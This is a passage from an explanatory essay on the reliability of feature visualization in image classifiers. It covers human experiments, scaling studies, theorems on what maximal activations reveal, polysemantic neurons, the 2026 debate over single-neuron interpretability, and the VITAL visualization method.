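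| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy in which the square hides the more uniform area | 63% |

In the simple model above, a score of 60 percent means knowing the answer in 20 percent of the trials, and a score of 67 percent means knowing it in 34 percent. With the synthetic pictures, participants therefore knew the answer in about 14 more trials out of 100. The synthetic pictures did no better than real photographs, although the main argument for using them is that they isolate what causes the activation. Lack of effort can't explain the low scores, since the two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers.

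The task is hard partly because the square covers about 16 percent of a 224 × 224 picture, so it can easily hide a hand and part of the fish together. Participants also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit. Scores were close to or just above chance for most units and much higher for a few. Summit's hand units could be among the easy ones, but an average over random units doesn't show whether they are.

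### Newer and larger networks

Later networks might be easier to interpret than InceptionV1. A network with more units could have a separate unit for each feature, and a network trained on more pictures might use features closer to those that people use. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task.

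The study compared nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two of the networks were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's million or so. At least 63 crowd workers judged a random selection of units from each network. The dataset covers 767 units and contains more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

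With real photographs as references, the workers were right about 80 percent of the time, whichever network the units came from, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were no more accurate for any of the newer networks than for InceptionV1, and slightly less accurate for the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Synthetic references helped less than real ones in every network for which the researchers made them. They helped more for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which supports the use of robust models in the surveys of ImageNet.

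Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Scores dropped sharply with real references and fell almost to chance with synthetic references.

A photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations still activates the unit far more than most photographs do. But about 12,800 of ImageNet's training photographs activate it even more, roughly ten times the number of tench photographs. This matters for Summit's counts because Summit records a unit for a photograph when the unit is among the most strongly activated in its layer, even if thousands of other photographs activate that unit more. A high count for "tench" may therefore come largely from moderately strong activations, while the visualization represents the unit's extreme response.

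### Different routes through the network

These experiments measured what people learn from a picture. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activations that synthetic and real pictures produce inside the network. They optimized the synthetic pictures to raise InceptionV1's class scores, because the meaning of a class score is known in advance. If a picture optimized for "tench" shows what the network detects in photographs of tench, it should activate much the same units as those photographs in each layer.

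For each layer, the researchers measured the rank correlation between the activations that two pictures produce. It is high if the same units are the most active in both. They compared synthetic pictures with photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{syn}}$), photographs of the same class with one another ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), and photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$). They then put the result on a common scale:

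$$R=\frac{\rho_{\text{syn}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means the synthetic picture resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and an $R$ of 0 means it resembles them no more than an unrelated photograph does. For example, if in some layer two photographs of tench have a correlation of 0.50, a tench and an airplane 0.30, and a tench and the synthetic tench 0.32, then $R$ is 0.1.

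Averaged over classes, $R$ was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

Low values in the earliest layers matter little, because synthetic pictures have unusual colours and textures. Low values in the middle layers matter more, because these layers have units for parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the same units for ears and paws as a photograph does. Even an ideal picture might score below 1, though probably not close to 0, because photographs of a class tend to share a background that a good visualization would leave out.

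The check covered only class scores, so it doesn't directly test inner units, such as a hand unit in the middle of the network. It still puts in doubt the synthetic picture that represents each unit, which might activate the unit through different lower units than the ones Summit's graph connects to it. Summit's counts and connections are unaffected because they come from real photographs.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized pictures for a network that predicts the activity of brain regions from what a person sees. They could compare the pictures with what the regions were already known to respond to. All five runs for a face region produced facial features. All five for a region that responds to scenes and buildings produced parallel lines, and a viewer who didn't know the region's role would probably have concluded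 that it detects parallel lines. The optimized face also raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face, so even a recognizable picture can produce a response outside the normal range.

### What a maximum leaves open

A visualization shows where a unit's response peaks, and a mathematical function can peak in the same place as another and behave differently everywhere else. In an invented example, let $x_1$ be the amount of hand in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of fish, each from 0 to 1. Two units respond as follows:

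$$f_A=0.9\,x_1+0.1\,x_2,\qquad f_B=0.1\,x_1+0.9\,x_2$$

Two units, A and B, could both reach their maximum activation of 1 when a hand and a fish are fully present, and their minimum of 0 when neither is. A perfect visualization would therefore show a hand holding a fish for both units. But for a hand without a fish, unit A might have an activation of 0.9 and unit B an activation of 0.1. Someone who had seen only the visualization would have to make the same prediction for both, and even the safest guess, 0.5, would be off by 0.4 for each unit.

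This also weakens the argument that a search that starts from noise adds a fish only if the fish raises the activation. The fish raises unit A's activation slightly, and even a slight increase is enough for it to appear in the optimized picture.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that a viewer knows exactly which input gives a unit its highest activation and which gives its lowest, along with both values. The viewer may use any method $D$ to turn this information into a prediction for every possible input. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. The theorem states that, for every method $D$ and every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualization for which

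$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-D(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

No method can therefore guarantee a better result than the midpoint guess, which ignores what the visualization shows. The researchers also asked whether a viewer could at least tell if an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The answers depend on what else the viewer knows about the unit:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Guaranteed prediction of the activation? | Guaranteed to tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
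|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained network | No | No |
| Its response is monotonic, convex or made of linear pieces | No | No |
| Its response changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| Its response is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| Its response is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| Its response never changes | Yes | Yes |

Image classifiers take many thousands of inputs, so the cases with a guarantee have no practical use for them. Real visualizations also contain less information than the proofs assume, because gradient search may not find the true maximum.

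However, the proofs concern the worst case over all possible inputs, including meaningless static, and over all units that share a visualization. Visualizations may still usually be informative about the units of real networks, and the 82 percent in the first experiment suggests that they often are, at least at the extremes. The proofs also don't cover other tests a researcher can run, such as measuring the unit's activation on photographs of hands.

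Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. By this standard, Hohman and colleagues used it well when the finger and hand units led them to look at the tench photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead.

### A unit for hands and tentacles

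A visualization can be accurate as far as it goes and still miss part of what a unit does. Suppose that a unit responds to hands and also, somewhat less strongly, to the pinkish, finger-like tentacles of sea anemones. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Its synthetic picture shows a hand, because a hand activates it most, and so do its ten top patches. ImageNet has a class for anemone fish, which live among these tentacles. With 1,000 pictures in each class, the counts might be:

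| Why the unit is on a picture's list | "Tench" | "Anemone fish" |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 580 | 10 |
| Tentacles | 20 | 590 |
| Count | 600 | 600 |

Summit would show the same count and the same picture of a hand for both the tench and the anemone fish. An auditor might conclude that people usually hold up both fish for the camera, which would be correct only for the tench. Looking at the photographs in each class would quickly show the difference.

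The second meaning also affects how to interpret reliance. Suppose the unit is in the last layer, its activation is 6 for hands and 4 for tentacles, and its weight for "tench" is 0.5. A hand then adds 3 to the tench score, and tentacles add 2. But another unit might respond only to tentacles, with an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5, which would cancel those 2 points. Hands would then raise the tench score and tentacles would not, even though the first unit responds to both.

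Superposition is the storage of features in overlapping combinations of units. It would let a network represent more features than it has units, and it has been the leading explanation for polysemantic units. If superposition is common, a list of single units poorly describes what the network has detected.

### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that single neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and studied both image classifiers and language models. The essay disputes the standard interpretation of the best-known polysemantic units, including one in an image classifier that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

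When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. In the essay, Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which weak visualization tools made worse, and not to superposition. With architectural improvements that have since become common, but the same training data and network size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

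This is encouraging for future audits but not for the tench graph, because Hohman and colleagues used the original InceptionV1. If Cammarata is right, unit names are least reliable in the graph's top layer.

The result also seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which crowd workers did no better on newer architectures. But the two studies measured different things. The workers had to predict activations from a few pictures, while Cammarata judged whether a neuron has an understandable role. It would be useful to test people on the two-photograph task using units from the improved InceptionV1. Cammarata calls the essay's claim a working hypothesis.

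Most of the other evidence from 2026 concerns language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few features at a time. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain briefly.

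*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is especially relevant to the hand and tentacle example. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron in a language model and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

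The test covers only concepts that a unit contributes "at once". A unit that responds to a hand in one photograph and to tentacles in another would pass, because it contributes only one concept each time. Its count for a class would still be ambiguous, because Summit adds up activations across all the photographs regardless of their cause. So the finding doesn't remove the problem with counts, even if it holds for image classifiers.

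The claims about language models have also drawn criticism. The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model, in which keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on the error to 23 open language models. Within a model family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Following every neuron involved would therefore take more work in a larger model, even if each neuron were easy to interpret.

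### More pictures for each unit

Researchers who use feature visualization rarely rely on a single picture. Summit, for instance, displays patches of real images and several different synthetic pictures for each unit. This should help when a unit responds to two different things, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it.

Experiments with people only partly support using visualizations to learn what a unit detects. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants who saw a single strongly activating picture answered correctly about 65 percent of the time if it was synthetic and 73 percent if it was real. Showing nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating pictures raised these rates to 72 and 91 percent, so the additional pictures helped much more when they were real. For judging the effect of covering part of a photograph, a mixture of five real and four synthetic pictures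 was no better than either kind alone.

If two things always occur together in a dataset, more pictures from it can't show which one a unit detects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented translation model. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might detect either doctors or men, and no example from that data can settle which. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could settle it. Similarly, a photograph of a hand without a fish could show whether a hand unit detects hands or fish.

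### Matching real activations instead of maximizing one

Newer methods try to improve the synthetic picture. For an inner unit, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects 50 real patches that activate the unit strongly and records how strongly they activate the channels of earlier layers. It then adjusts a synthetic picture until the picture's activations in those layers have a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the unit's activation.

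To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts the values in each channel and matches the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest of a channel's $n$ values for the synthetic picture, and $r_{(i)}$ the average $i$-th largest value for the real patches, the method reduces

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)}-r_{(i)}\big)^2$$

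Suppose a fingertip channel has sorted values of 8, 7, 1 and 0 for real patches. A synthetic picture that repeats fingertips everywhere might have values of 8, 8, 8 and 8. Maximizing the activation would favour the repetition, but the formula gives it a penalty of 28.5. The formula compares sorted values, so the synthetic picture doesn't have to copy the layout of a real one.

The real patches also include whatever surrounds the feature that the unit detects. If they all show fingers on a fish, matching their activations would also reproduce the fish. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, calculated backwards through the network. A channel that detects scales should then count for little if it contributes nothing to a unit that detects hands. Without this weighting, VITAL would have the same weakness as dataset examples. How well the weighting works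 depends on the accuracy of the relevance calculation.

Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures on 58 people. Participants rated how well a picture matched a class name, rated how well a picture of an inner unit matched real patches that activate it, and described a picture in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Participants' descriptions of its pictures were closer to the correct class name, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher than for other methods on a scale where 1 means identical.

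The descriptions are the most convincing part of the study because participants had no hint about the right answer. However, the descriptions were of whole classes, not inner units. The ratings of inner units favour VITAL because participants judged how closely pictures resembled strongly activating patches, and VITAL is designed to produce that resemblance. A picture could match the patches closely and still include a fish that has no effect on the unit.

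Another study, with 42 people, followed the format of the 2021 experiment more closely. For nine inner units, participants were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL and 87 percent with the older method that searches over spatial frequencies. People using the older method in 2021 scored 67 percent, so the new questions were probably much easier. VITAL's 8-point advantage is therefore better evidence for the method than its 95 percent score, though nine units are a small sample.

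The method still has trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance, and participants had low confidence in some of the pictures of inner units. For one vision transformer, the pictures for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show the animal.

VITAL can also make a separate picture for each kind of thing a unit responds to. It sorts 1,000 image patches that strongly activate the unit into groups and visualizes each group. One channel of ResNet-50 responded to burritos and the bodies of dogs, and another to mattresses and racing cars. For the invented hand unit, this would produce a second picture with tentacles, but only if enough of the 1,000 patches show them. If hands activate the unit more strongly and are common in the training pictures, all 1,000 patches could show hands, and no picture would show the tentacles.
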